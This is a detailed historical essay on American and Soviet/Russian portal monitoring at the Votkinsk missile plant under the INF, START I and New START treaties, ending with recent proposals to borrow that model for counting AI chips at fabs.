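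Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, use the radar as one of three case studies and conclude that success in such disputes often depends more on politics than on technical facts. They argue that consultation works best when both governments want to avoid a political fight. Votkinsk is not one of their cases, but it fits this description because both governments wanted the treaties then under negotiation. The CargoScan dispute was also easier to resolve because it required only some new instructions, while the radar had to be torn down.

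### An ambiguity in 1990, a violation in 1993

Lifflander reports that the Americans declared the incident a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation. On the night itself, Peterson had gone further and stated that the Soviet side had denied the United States a treaty right.

One reason for the milder word could be that the texts did not settle whether the inspectors could scan before the detector tests and the agreed criteria were complete. Podvig and Woolf point out that no outside body judged compliance with these treaties. Each government judged for itself, often from unclear wording, and could raise a concern without concluding that the other had broken the treaty. The choice of word was therefore partly political, and in March 1990 the administration had good reasons for restraint. In its compliance report that year, it noted an "encouraging change" in the Soviet approach. A formal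 finding of violation would have given Helms the evidence he wanted about a problem the experts were already solving.

The label later changed. In February 1991 President Bush wrote to Congress that "several new compliance issues" had arisen (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The government's March 1993 report listed the CargoScan refusal among six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty.

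The form of that report may explain the change. The Senate had asked for it as a condition of approving START I, and wanted one list of "violations or probable violations" and another of actions that complied, which left no place for ambiguous cases. Oddly, the report classed a dispute over procedures that ended when the United States changed its own procedures as a violation. It classed the hidden SS-23s, by then known to number 72 in three countries, as only a probable violation, because the treaty's wording on transfers to allies was less clear.

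Hafemeister judged that none of the six violations was militarily significant, and that they came mostly from Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. Besides the CargoScan incident, they included SS-20s that Soviet crews had briefly parked outside the boundaries of two destruction sites. Hafemeister was not a neutral reader, since he had worked for the Senate committee's majority, which favoured the treaties, and he thought the 1993 report was poor. But his judgement on CargoScan still seems right, because even three smuggled SS-20s would have added little to Soviet forces.

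In 1992, Baker gave the Senate a stricter test, saying that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk. The refusal hardly amounts to a pattern, since it ended within a month and Harahan treats it as the one major exception in the second and third years of inspections at the two plants.

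## 1991 to 2001: START I keeps the inspectors and drops the X-ray

Negotiators were still writing START I when the CargoScan dispute ended, and Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991. The treaty limited long-range missiles and bombers rather than banning them, and it covered the SS-25. American inspectors at Votkinsk, who had spent three years letting the SS-25 through as the permitted missile, would now have to count it.

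### From a forbidden missile to a running total

Under the INF Treaty, the best result at the gate was to find nothing, and the monthly total of missiles had no bearing on compliance because no treaty capped the SS-25. START I made the total matter. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the US government's official commentary on the rules, monitoring would "assist in counting the number of mobile ICBMs that are produced". (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile.)

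Satellites can count missile silos, which don't move, but they can easily miss a mobile missile that has left its garage. Counting the launch trucks is not enough either, because a crew that has fired one missile could load another. START I therefore also limited non-deployed mobile missiles, which are kept without a launcher and can be stored in any large shed.

Monitoring the factory gate avoids this problem because every new missile passes through it, at a time the host announces. The number of missiles a country should still have is the number it declared at the start, plus those that have left the gate, minus those it has fired in tests or destroyed in front of inspectors.

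The sum would be wrong if a country had a second, secret factory. START I addressed this partly by putting a serial number on every mobile missile and partly through suspect-site inspections, which were short visits to listed plants that could assemble mobile missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes START's monitoring as a way both to confirm that the limits were being kept and to detect and deter cheating.

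A plant qualified for continuous monitoring if it did final assembly of mobile missiles that travel in canisters, or assembled the first stage of mobile missiles that travel in pieces. The treaty named three:

- Votkinsk, which made the SS-25;
- Pavlograd in Ukraine, which made the SS-24, a missile with several warheads;
- Promontory, Utah, where the Thiokol company assembled first stages for the American Peacekeeper.

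Magna was not on the list. The United States kept its Peacekeepers in silos, but the treaty treated them as mobile for these purposes. Without that, the Soviet Union would have had no American plant to watch, so reciprocity probably explains this choice, as it had explained the choice of Magna.

### What the negotiators took from Votkinsk

Much of the INF text carried over into START I, including the single portal, the two smaller exits and the limits on the monitors' buildings. The treaty uses "monitors" for the people who live at the gate and reserves "inspectors" for those who make short visits.

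Some new rules tightened the perimeter. The host had to build and maintain a fence and set aside an agreed strip outside it for the other side's equipment. No open tunnels, culverts or canals could cross the strip. The plant could have four extra doors for people, as long as they were too narrow for a missile.

Other rules addressed problems the Americans had faced at Votkinsk. After the telephone failures there, START I kept the two embassy lines, added a commercial one and allowed satellite equipment as a backup. Monitors could use the satellite link once they and the escort agreed that they could not get a fax through to their own country within 20 minutes. The host also had to define, where possible, a zone in which monitors could walk between the gate and their quarters without asking permission.

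The negotiators also gave up some detail in START I, where the United States listed its monitoring equipment only by type, without the model numbers in the 1989 Memorandum. The companion analysis of the treaty's annexes, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the right makes and quantities depend on the site and on whether the monitors can repair or replace what breaks, which the Americans at Votkinsk had already learned from difficult experience.

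START I changed the rules for the kind of dispute that had stopped the railcar in March 1990. It let the host decide whether equipment could do something unconnected with the treaty, a point the Memorandum had left open. An escort could impound any item he believed had such a function, and the monitors had to stop using installed equipment if the host decided it had one. They could take the dispute to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's counterpart to the Special Verification Commission, but had to leave the equipment off in the meantime.

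The other change favoured the monitors. They were authorised to start using equipment once both sides had signed the shipment's inventory, provided they had already handed over the manuals and installation drawings. On balance, though, START I gave the host a stronger written veto than it had held in 1990.

Each side could keep a list of up to 300 monitors, according to the State Department's text of the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The other side could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject a proposed inspector only over a criminal case or an earlier expulsion. The official commentary says this is because monitors stay longer and move about more freely, so they worry counter-intelligence officers more.

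### A missile and a crate at the START gate

The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, the treaty's Annex 5, sets out what happens when a railcar with a missile is about to leave.

1. At least 30 minutes before the car reaches the portal, an escort declares that it holds a limited missile, and gives the number and type in writing. Each canister may hold only one missile.
2. The monitors look inside the car.
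3. They read the serial number on the canister.
4. They look at the canister and measure it, at points the escort chooses, to check that it matches the dimensions listed for the declared type. After that, the canister is "not subject to further inspection".

The monitors had no right to open this canister, and START I had no equivalent of the INF Treaty's eight interior viewings. The listed dimensions came from the two governments' data exchange, and each side could check them at exhibitions of the other's missiles, stages and canisters. The Soviet side argued that exhibiting a fully fuelled SS-25 outside a factory would be dangerous and technically difficult. The Americans accepted this argument and obtained the same exemption for their Trident II submarine missile.

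The rules are much longer when the host declares that a vehicle big enough to hold a missile does not contain one. The escort must satisfy the monitors that this is true, and may choose whether to let them measure the space inside, weigh the vehicle or look into it. If they find a crate large enough for a missile, the escort must also let them measure the crate, or else open it or take out its contents. The escort must also show that a launch canister declared empty is empty, usually by removing an end cap.

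At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, the monitors could also check smaller loads up to five times a year to confirm that no first-stage motor was leaving with its nozzle attached. When the treaty was signed, this applied to Pavlograd but not Votkinsk. Without these checks, a host could have sent motors to a hidden plant for assembly, a gap that the INF Treaty had left open for single SS-20 stages.

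Railcars at the plant sometimes had to go out through the portal just to turn round, which would have triggered an inspection each time. The commission agreed to let them out without one if the host gave 30 minutes' notice, two monitors went along and nobody unloaded anything.

The State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal*, Annex 9 of the protocol, lists the different equipment each government planned to use. The Americans planned infrared beams to measure passing vehicles, road sensors, seals for unused gates, and cameras no more than 50 metres apart along the fence that could raise an alarm when something moved. They also listed devices to authenticate the signals from their sensors, which the 1989 Memorandum had put off. The Soviet side listed no authentication devices. It planned to use cameras on masts, magnetic sensors, and a cable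 strung twice along the fence to signal a breach and its location. It also planned to bring a tool for measuring the tension of the American fence.

Both lists include scales, but the host had to supply them, and monitors could weigh a vehicle only if the escort chose weighing as the method of proof.

### Why there was no X-ray

Unlike the INF Treaty, START did not allow radiographic imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* (2007), a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon body that by then ran the American post. The treaty text is slightly more permissive. Annex 9 lists no imaging equipment, but Annex 5 lets the host choose imaging to prove that a container or canister does not hold a missile, if it gives six months' notice so that the other side can install a machine.

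The official commentary notes that the equipment is missing but gives no reason. The most likely reason is that START I reversed the host's incentives. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to guard against a banned SS-20 being declared as a permitted SS-25, and only equipment that could see into the canister would expose the lie. Under START I, each declared missile counted against the host's own limit, so the host had little reason to declare one falsely. Inspectors instead had to guard against missiles being passed off as other cargo. That would explain why the checks were so light for declared missiles and so thorough for everything else, and why imaging survived only for loads declared to contain no missiles.

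A host could still gain by declaring one type of missile and shipping another that carried more warheads. CargoScan would have been a poor way to detect this, because missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads.

Secrecy probably mattered to both sides as well. A right to X-ray declared missiles would have let Soviet inspectors at Promontory scan stages of the Peacekeeper, one of the newest American missiles. The United States had risked much less at Magna because the Pershing II was already being phased out. The dispute of March 1990 had also shown both governments how much trouble a single machine could cause. There is no documentation that the negotiators reasoned this way, and the change in incentives seems enough to explain the outcome without these motives.

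The Americans also lost no monitoring rights at Votkinsk until 31 May 2001, because the INF Treaty's rules, including the right to image, still applied there.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate had to establish | No SS-20 left the plant | How many mobile missiles left |
| Opening a declared missile's canister | Eight times a year | No right |
| Imaging a declared missile | Every one | No right |
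| Imaging other loads | No provision | If the host chose it |
| Serial number | No provision | On every mobile missile |

### One missile and its number

The treaty calls the serial number a unique identifier. In practice it was the factory's own production number, which the host applied with its own technology. Soviet negotiators said their identifiers might be part of a longer number and that they would cover up the rest.

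Under START I, when Votkinsk finished an SS-25, the plant put one number on the canister and another on the first stage inside, and the two stayed paired for the missile's life. Russia reported the numbers to the United States within five days. Before the railcar reached the portal, an escort told the monitors which number to expect. They read the number off the canister, and if everything matched, the missile left for its base.

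Two years later, crews at that base took their launchers into the countryside for an exercise. When Russia announced the end of the exercise, the United States could inspect up to 40% of the participating bases, and at least one. It had 48 hours to get a team into the country and name the bases. The launchers and missiles had to stay put until the inspectors arrived and read the number on each missile in the garages and the maintenance area. Launchers that had not yet returned were exempt if Russia gave their coordinates. Inspectors could read the numbers on both deployed and non-deployed missiles, according to the State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*.

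Every missile had to carry the identifying number of one that the host had listed when the treaty began, or of one that it had since reported and the monitors had seen leave the factory. A missile with an unknown number would be evidence of a secret plant or an unwatched exit, even if the base held only its permitted 36 missiles. Without the numbers, a team that counted 36 would know only that the base was not over its limit.

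This makes sampling much more powerful. Suppose a country has 300 mobile missiles, ten of which it never declared, mixed at random among the rest. If inspectors read the numbers on 45 missiles, they have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A careful cheat would keep the ten away from any base open to inspection. But then a satellite might spot one where no missile should be, and the crews of the hidden missiles could hardly train with the others.

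The host made the identifying numbers, so it could put a copy of a legitimate number on a hidden missile, and inspectors would notice only if they saw both missiles. The order to keep missiles in place after an exercise helped a little, because the host could not move a missile from one inspected base to another while the teams were travelling.

The other weak point was the missiles that already existed when the treaty was signed. Soviet negotiators said that they did not know with great certainty which first stage was in which canister, and that opening the canisters to find out would be an unacceptable burden. The Americans settled for the number on the canister, which the Soviet side promised not to change. For newer missiles, inspectors could compare the canister number with the number on the first stage when a crew took the missile out to destroy it.

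Checking numbers could also make it unnecessary to open containers. Under one arrangement that the Department of Defense has published, American inspectors agreed not to record an ambiguity over unopened containers of SS-25 first stages if they were satisfied that each container matched Russian photographs and that its number belonged to a missile attributed to Votkinsk.

### Votkinsk, Pavlograd and Promontory

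START I came into force on 5 December 1994, and the Americans began monitoring under it at both Votkinsk and Pavlograd in January 1995. Votkinsk was easy because the post already existed. The two governments had agreed in 1991 to harmonise the INF and START rules there, and the United States gave up its right to survey the site. A Department of Defense list of the commission's decisions includes one on running INF and START monitoring at Votkinsk at the same time, and another on changes to the portal equipment.

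By then Pavlograd was in independent Ukraine. The Americans stayed less than five months, and according to DTRA the two governments agreed to stop on 31 May 1995. START I let monitoring continue until that date at any plant that had stopped producing mobile missiles before 31 May 1994, which suggests that Pavlograd had done so. The negotiators of 1991 presumably expected this clause to guarantee a much longer stay, but the treaty took more than three years to come into force. After May 1995 Pavlograd was open only to suspect-site inspections, which shared a quota of 15 a year with another type of visit, with at most two a year at any one site.

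Russia almost certainly never stationed monitors at Promontory. DTRA writes that the Russian post "was to be located" at Thiokol's plant, and that the right to "establish and conduct" monitoring there expired on 27 April 2001, which suggests that the post never opened. The likely reasons are that Russia already had a team at Magna, also in Utah, and was short of money for a second post in the 1990s. Russia also had less need to monitor the Peacekeeper than the Americans had to monitor the SS-25, because satellites could count the Peacekeeper's silos.

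(DTRA calls the Thiokol plant the Peacekeeper's final assembly site. The Federation of American Scientists text describes it as the place that assembled the first stage, which fits the treaty better, because the Peacekeeper travelled in stages.)

So of the three plants in the treaty, START monitors watched two, and only one for longer than five months.

### A new missile in an old canister

Inspectors could examine only the outside of a canister, so they could not distinguish two types of missile shipped in identical canisters. This became a problem in 2007. Votkinsk was by then making the SS-27 (Topol-M), a single-warhead successor to the SS-25, while Russia's older missiles with several warheads were wearing out. Russia flight-tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

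START I barred countries from adding warheads to an existing missile type. A new type had to differ substantially from the old ones, and its canister needed visible differences related to its function so that inspectors could tell them apart. The RS-24 was essentially the same missile as the Topol-M. Podvig and Woolf conclude that it would normally have counted as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have fielded.

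The United States apparently decided not to press the point. In December 2007 the commission agreed that Russia would paint or otherwise mark the RS-24's launcher and add a removable red section to the front end of its canister. The red section does not affect how the missile works, so it hardly meets the requirement for a functional difference, but it let inspectors who could see only the outside of a canister tell the two types apart. Podvig and Woolf treat the episode as a success for consultation, and it was, in the sense that the treaty survived. But that success depended on the United States accepting a label where the treaty required a real difference.

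Other disagreements were still unresolved when START I expired, according to a 95-page State Department document that The Moscow Times reported on in July 2010. The document, condensed from a classified report to Congress, described the treaty as a success and found that Russia had stayed within its central limits throughout. But it also cited "a number of long-standing compliance issues" that had come up in the commission. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, said that all of these disputes had since been dropped and had no practical bearing on the new treaty.

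## 2001 to 2010: one plant watched, then none

In the spring of 2001 Russia lost both its rights to monitor American missile plants within five weeks. Its START I right at Promontory lapsed on 27 April, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper. The INF Treaty's 13 years of inspections ended at midnight on 31 May, and the Russian team left Magna. The Americans lost their INF rights at Votkinsk the same night but stayed on under START I, because the plant was still making mobile missiles. They continued monitoring there for the next eight and a half years, when Russia had no monitors at any American plant.

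### How equal rights became unequal

START I allowed monitoring of a plant only while it built missiles that the treaty treated as mobile, and the rule was the same for both countries. The United States stopped building such missiles and Russia did not, so monitoring became one-sided without either government breaking a promise.

The INF posts closed under procedures that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed in an amendment to the Memorandum of Agreement, signed in Geneva on 14 December 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000). In remarks that International Information Programs published in May 2001, an American official counted 540 American inspections of all kinds over the 13 years and 311 by the other parties. The missile ban continued, but from June 2001 each government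 had to check compliance with satellites and its other national means, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

Without X-rays and interior viewings, the Americans at Votkinsk could no longer have detected an SS-20 hidden in an SS-25 canister, but by 2001 the risk of this was small.

Later press reports confused the two plants in Utah. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) linked the Russian departure from Magna to the end of American ICBM production. Russia lost its right to monitor Promontory because that production ended, but the Russians would have had to leave Magna on 31 May 2001 whatever the United States was building.

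Russia had also never used its right to monitor at Promontory, according to both the Federation of American Scientists' list of American START sites and a 2001 Arms Control Association report. This weakens its later complaint about one-sided monitoring, though it did have a team at Magna until the end of May 2001.

### A quiet post

The Americans kept up to 30 DTRA staff and contractors at Votkinsk, who served for three, six or 18 weeks at a time. They had much less to do than the teams of the 1980s, when the Soviet Union produced dozens of missiles a year. By 2010 Russia was adding six or seven a year on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. One inspector called the work "very monotonous" and said months could go by without a missile to inspect.

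Even specialists lost track of the post. In November 2009 the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis asked readers of his blog whether Americans were still there, and said that people in his field had been debating the question (Lewis 2009, *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*). The latest news item he could find was from 2006, though he had also found a Facebook group for the post.

Even a month without a missile provided useful information, because the monitors watched continuously and could report that none had left. Satellite photographs taken every few days could show only that none was visible when they were taken.

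### The proposal of 2008

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009. Russia wanted a successor of the same kind, with limits on warheads and on the missiles and bombers that carry them. The George W. Bush administration wanted something simpler. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration proposed to build on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, in which the two countries had agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each at the end of 2012. The Moscow Treaty had no verification rules, but an annex to the new agreement would have kept some of START's monitoring.

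In the autumn of 2008 the administration sent Moscow a draft that limited warheads and did not provide for monitoring at Votkinsk. John Rood, a senior State Department official, said at the time that it had gone out in late October, but Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state for verification, later said she had sent it in November.

DeSutter explained the omission to The Washington Times (2009), saying the administration had decided "not to limit delivery vehicles" and so did not need to count every missile Russia produced. Her reasoning is mostly sound. Missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads, so the monitors could not count warheads, and a treaty that limited only warheads set no ceiling on missiles. Counting missiles would still have had some value, because a country cannot deploy more missile warheads than its missiles can carry.

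The Obama administration went back to limiting both warheads and delivery vehicles. In July 2009 Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, agreed that the limits would fall between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads and between 500 and 1,100 delivery vehicles. A count of new missiles was useful again, and DeSutter said her proposal had not stopped the new administration from asking for one.

Obama's officials told Congress that they "got stuck" with a deal the Bush administration had made. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, agreed that they could not have reopened it. He also thought Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican who was protesting the loss of verification, should have protested in 2008. An aide to Kyl replied that verification had become more important because Obama wanted deeper cuts. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009), Lewis was astonished by DeSutter's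 claim that Obama could simply have added the monitoring back. He pointed out that Bush officials had made the offer when they must have known Obama was about to win the election.

The claim that the 2008 draft left Obama stuck is only partly convincing. Russia had not accepted the draft, so it bound nobody, though it weakened the American position because the Bush administration had already told Moscow that it could do without the post. But Russia's opposition was older than the draft. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Foreign Relations Committee's report on the new treaty, noted that Moscow had made clear "years ago" that it would oppose monitoring at Votkinsk after START I expired, and gave this as one reason neither administration insisted on keeping the post. The committee's Democratic majority could have gained more by blaming Bush alone, which makes the explanation more credible.

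### Moscow's refusal and the last day

On 20 October 2009 American and Russian officials signed documents on how to close the post. The public learned of them from The Washington Times on 1 December, four days before START I expired.

Russia's main argument was that monitoring had become one-way. A source close to the talks told RIA Novosti that Russian inspectors had not monitored an American plant since 2001, and that the two sides had plenty of other measures available. Analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* thought the Kremlin was taking a hard line because it believed a weakened Moscow had conceded too much in START I. Sergei Markov, a member of parliament from the ruling party, said the balance of power had been 50–50 in the Cold War and 90–10 in America's favour in the 1990s.

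The complaint was accurate, but it was less fair as a criticism of START I because the United States no longer had a plant making the kind of missile the treaty monitored. The Americans had offered plants for reciprocity before, including Magna in 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service, they classified the Peacekeeper as mobile partly to persuade Moscow to accept inspectors at its own plants. There is no sign that the Obama administration offered an American plant in 2009. A similar offer might not have been enough, but without one Moscow had little to gain by agreeing.

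Reports at the time disagreed on whether Washington still wanted monitoring to continue. RIA Novosti wrote on 4 December that Washington "insists" on it. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) carried a report that the United States had pushed for an extension and that Moscow had refused. But American officials had told The Washington Times that the administration had decided not to seek one, and the two governments had signed the closing documents six weeks earlier. The Americans most likely raised the matter earlier in the talks and then dropped it.

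The last 20 American monitors left Votkinsk on Friday 4 December 2009, a spokesman for the US embassy in Moscow told AFP, more than 21 years after Englund's team arrived. Negotiators in Geneva had hoped to agree on a temporary arrangement to continue some verification, but START I expired without one. Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working together "in the spirit" of the treaty. Another treaty entered into force 14 months after START I expired.

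### Could satellites do the counting?

The closure caused an argument in Washington about what the United States was losing. "You can't count mobile missiles from space," a Republican Senate aide told The Washington Times. He said American estimates had been "radically bad" before START I and the other treaties. Another aide said Russia could now deploy hundreds of missiles. Kimball answered that the United States had other ways to follow Russian production, including regular inspections, data exchanges and tracking of test flights. He said the importance of the loss would depend on what the negotiators put in its place.

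The aide was right about the old estimates. The Foreign Relations Committee, which supported the new treaty, reported that inspections had shown some pre-START estimates of Soviet weapons production to be too high. Satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and analysts found it hard to tell a missile shipment from other traffic when a plant was busy.

The fear of hundreds of missiles was exaggerated, at least at the production rate of the time. At seven missiles a year, Russia would have needed more than 14 years to build 100, even if it hid every one. If it had secretly doubled its output and hidden the extra seven a year, it would have had 70 hidden missiles after ten years. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, cited an estimate that Russia would have 396 deployed launchers under the new treaty, so 70 extra missiles would not have been trivial. But Russia would also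 have needed trained crews and either hidden launchers or a plan to reload its existing ones.

Production could also rise. The head of Russia's missile forces had recently said that assembly and deployment of the RS-24 would start once START I expired. The Americans were leaving just as Votkinsk was due to start assembling a missile that could carry several warheads, which was probably the best argument for staying.

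### What New START used instead

Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Three measures together replaced the monitors at Votkinsk.

1. At least 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its plant, Russia had to notify the United States and give the missile's serial number. American satellites could then watch the plant and perhaps see the missile leave.
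2. The number went into a shared database that recorded the location of every missile and heavy bomber. Each side had to report most changes within five days.
3. Inspectors who visited a base could read the numbers there and compare them with the database.

(The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, an overview of the agreement, has the notice due "within 48 hours" of a departure, which could mean afterwards. A late notice would be no use for pointing a satellite, and both the Senate committee and the Congressional Research Service put it at least 48 hours before.)

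| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| A new mobile missile leaves Votkinsk | Monitors see it and read its number | Russia gives notice and reports the number |
| Limit on mobile missiles in storage | 250 | None |
| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
| After a field exercise by mobile missiles | Notice and a right to inspect | Neither |
| Warheads on an inspected missile | No more than the number listed for its type | The actual number |
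| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |

Gottemoeller's article *New START*, written for the ratification debate, defended the lower number of inspections. She wrote that the Soviet Union had declared 70 sites open to inspection when START I took effect, and that Russia now had 35. By her figures, the new treaty allowed about one inspection for every two sites, compared with two for every five under START I.

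That comparison makes New START look better than it should, because many of the 70 sites had closed while START I was in force. By 2009, START I's 28 inspections would have covered roughly the same 35 sites. Her better argument was that one visit under the new treaty could do work that had previously taken two, such as checking the missiles at a base and counting the warheads on one of them. Her article does not mention Votkinsk.

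### Was it a good trade?

How strong the replacement was depends on what the treaty limited. The gate count had helped verify START I's cap on stored mobile missiles, but New START limited deployed missiles and launchers and did not cap stored missiles. The gate had never counted launchers. A few weeks before the signing, the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argued that only a treaty's limits can justify its verification measures, and that collecting more intelligence is not reason enough. By this standard, New START needed the gate much less than START I had.

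Obama's treaty limited only deployed missiles, which inspectors could see at their bases. This also answers DeSutter's claim that anyone who wanted to limit missiles should have kept monitoring Votkinsk.

The standard is a little too strict, because stored missiles still mattered. A country with many of them could leave the treaty and deploy them, or reload its launchers in a war. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the United States would therefore still need an estimate of Russia's mobile missiles. Critics worried that Russia could still duplicate serial numbers, as it could have under START I, and could slip extra missiles into a base after an exercise, since it no longer had to announce exercises or accept inspections after them.

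The 48-hour notice told the Americans when to look for missiles that Russia had declared, but the main weakness remained, because they also needed to know about any it had not declared. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites would spot one in ten undeclared departures (the real figure is secret). If Russia shipped ten missiles without notice, the chance that the Americans would see at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For 30 missiles it is about 96%. The notice did make each sighting more valuable, because analysts would know that any missile they saw without one was a violation. But the true odds could be much worse if a plant timed its shipments for cloudy nights or gaps between satellites, which would not work against monitors at the gate.

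Gottemoeller's colleagues replied that they had kept "cradle-to-grave" monitoring, the term they had used for START I, of mobile missiles. This was an overstatement, because inspectors could follow a missile once its number was in the database but no longer saw it enter the force.

The testimony in the U.S. Senate report relied more on the claim that hidden missiles would not matter much than on catching every one. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, wrote that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant" cheating because of the verification rules and American forces. Extra Russian warheads would do little to submarines at sea, and the United States could add warheads to its own missiles in reply. In 1992, as director of central intelligence, Gates had told the Senate that the intelligence agencies would have difficulty counting stored mobile missiles under START I. The count had been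 doubtful even with monitors at the gate, mainly because nobody was sure how many missiles the Soviet Union had built before the monitors arrived.

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said that without New START the United States would have "no insight" into what Russia was doing, would have to guess, and might then build too few weapons or too many. Because START I had already expired, the Senate had to choose between New START and no treaty. Chilton's argument was a good reason to ratify, but it did not show that the negotiators had been right to give up continuous monitoring at Votkinsk.

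Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, acknowledged that the United States would not have the same oversight of Votkinsk but said that it had "a very good history" from START I. The Congressional Research Service similarly argued that Americans had counted Russia's missiles for 15 years, and that any the Soviet Union had hidden before the counting began would by now be old and poorly maintained.

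This seems right for 2010, and it means that New START worked as well as it did partly because the monitors it removed had left an unusually good starting figure. That figure would become less reliable each year as old missiles were retired and new ones left the plant without American monitors watching. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, thought that American intelligence agencies would probably have preferred to keep all of START I's provisions, including Votkinsk. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* opposed the treaty and called the new rules "not even a pale reflection" of the old ones.

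The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010. According to the text on GovInfo, the Senate also required the president to certify every year that the treaty's own measures, together with satellites and other national means, were enough to monitor Russia.

On balance, the negotiators made a defensible trade. Russia was building few missiles, the new limits did not depend on a production count, and Moscow firmly opposed the post. They gained serial numbers on every long-range missile and an actual count of warheads on the missiles they inspected. But they gave up the only measure that would have shown, without relying on a Russian declaration, how many missiles Votkinsk was producing.

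The replacement lasted until relations broke down. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. By June it was also withholding notifications about its nuclear forces, according to the State Department, and the United States withheld its own in response. If monitors had stayed at Votkinsk, they would probably have had to leave too, but after 13 more years of counting. The United States had already withdrawn from the INF Treaty in August 2019. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and an essay in a collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of the treaty, praised President Trump's decision not to extend it.

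After a Ukrainian strike on Votkinsk that month, analysts used satellite images to measure a hole of about 30 by 24 metres in a workshop roof, according to Militarnyi's *Missile Strike Destroys Galvanic Shop at Russia’s Iskander Missile Plant*. Such images do not show how many missiles the plant makes, so outsiders can only estimate its output. Hromadske's *Ukraine's General Staff verifies Flamingo hit on Russia's Votkinsk plant workshop* (2026) reports that the plant now makes the Oreshnik, a missile in the range that the INF Treaty banned.

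## 2023 to 2026: the missile plant gate as a model for counting AI chips

Governments that wanted to limit AI would have to measure something, and a trained AI model is only a file. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI systems with the weapons covered by treaties such as the INF Treaty, which could be physically measured. AI accelerators, the chips that train the models, are physical, and few plants can make them. Since 2023 several researchers have therefore proposed counting these chips, and some cite the missile plants.

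### Who cites the missile plants

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses the precedent most fully. One short passage describes portal monitoring at three unnamed plants, presumably Votkinsk, Magna and Pavlograd.

In an appendix, Baker applies the method to fabs, the factories that make chips. He imagines a treaty under which every advanced AI chip has an identifier and each country reports where its chips are. Inspectors at the fab's gate would look for undeclared chips going out and undeclared chip-making machines coming in. Meters on the machines would record output, and other inspectors would track the fab's purchases of materials. To under-report its output, a fab would have to evade all of these checks.

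Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion". He claims only that governments could verify a count of AI chips mainly with methods that have already worked in nuclear arms control. He tentatively judges the system highly reliable because a cheat would face at least five layers of checks. That is reasonable, but nobody has tried these layers on chips, and a government that controls the fab, the roads and the data centres could try to defeat several at once.

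*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions START I's continuous monitoring in one sentence, without naming a plant, and adds that fabs could be monitored continuously too. It describes inspectors who are always present to catch violations such as tampering with hardware. They would probably have to work inside the building, which no missile plant allowed.

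Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a START annex for "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring", but would use such monitoring at data centres, to stop chips from leaving. At fabs they would use inspectors, cameras, stock audits and employee interviews, which again goes well beyond monitoring a gate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American nonprofit behind their study, later published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft cites the INF Treaty's monitoring of missile production as a precedent for monitoring chip production.

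*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a post from Uppsala University, mentions Votkinsk in its opening lines but recommends a different model. Its analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties found that treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. The post concludes that a worldwide AI treaty would need a new inspectorate, with remote monitoring as its main tool and site visits as a backup. The figures are stronger evidence of what negotiators chose than of what worked.

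*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also starts from a precedent other than the missile plants, a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. The IAEA's work is closer to counting chips in one way, because it tracks material through many plants and owners, while the monitors at Votkinsk watched one factory with one customer.

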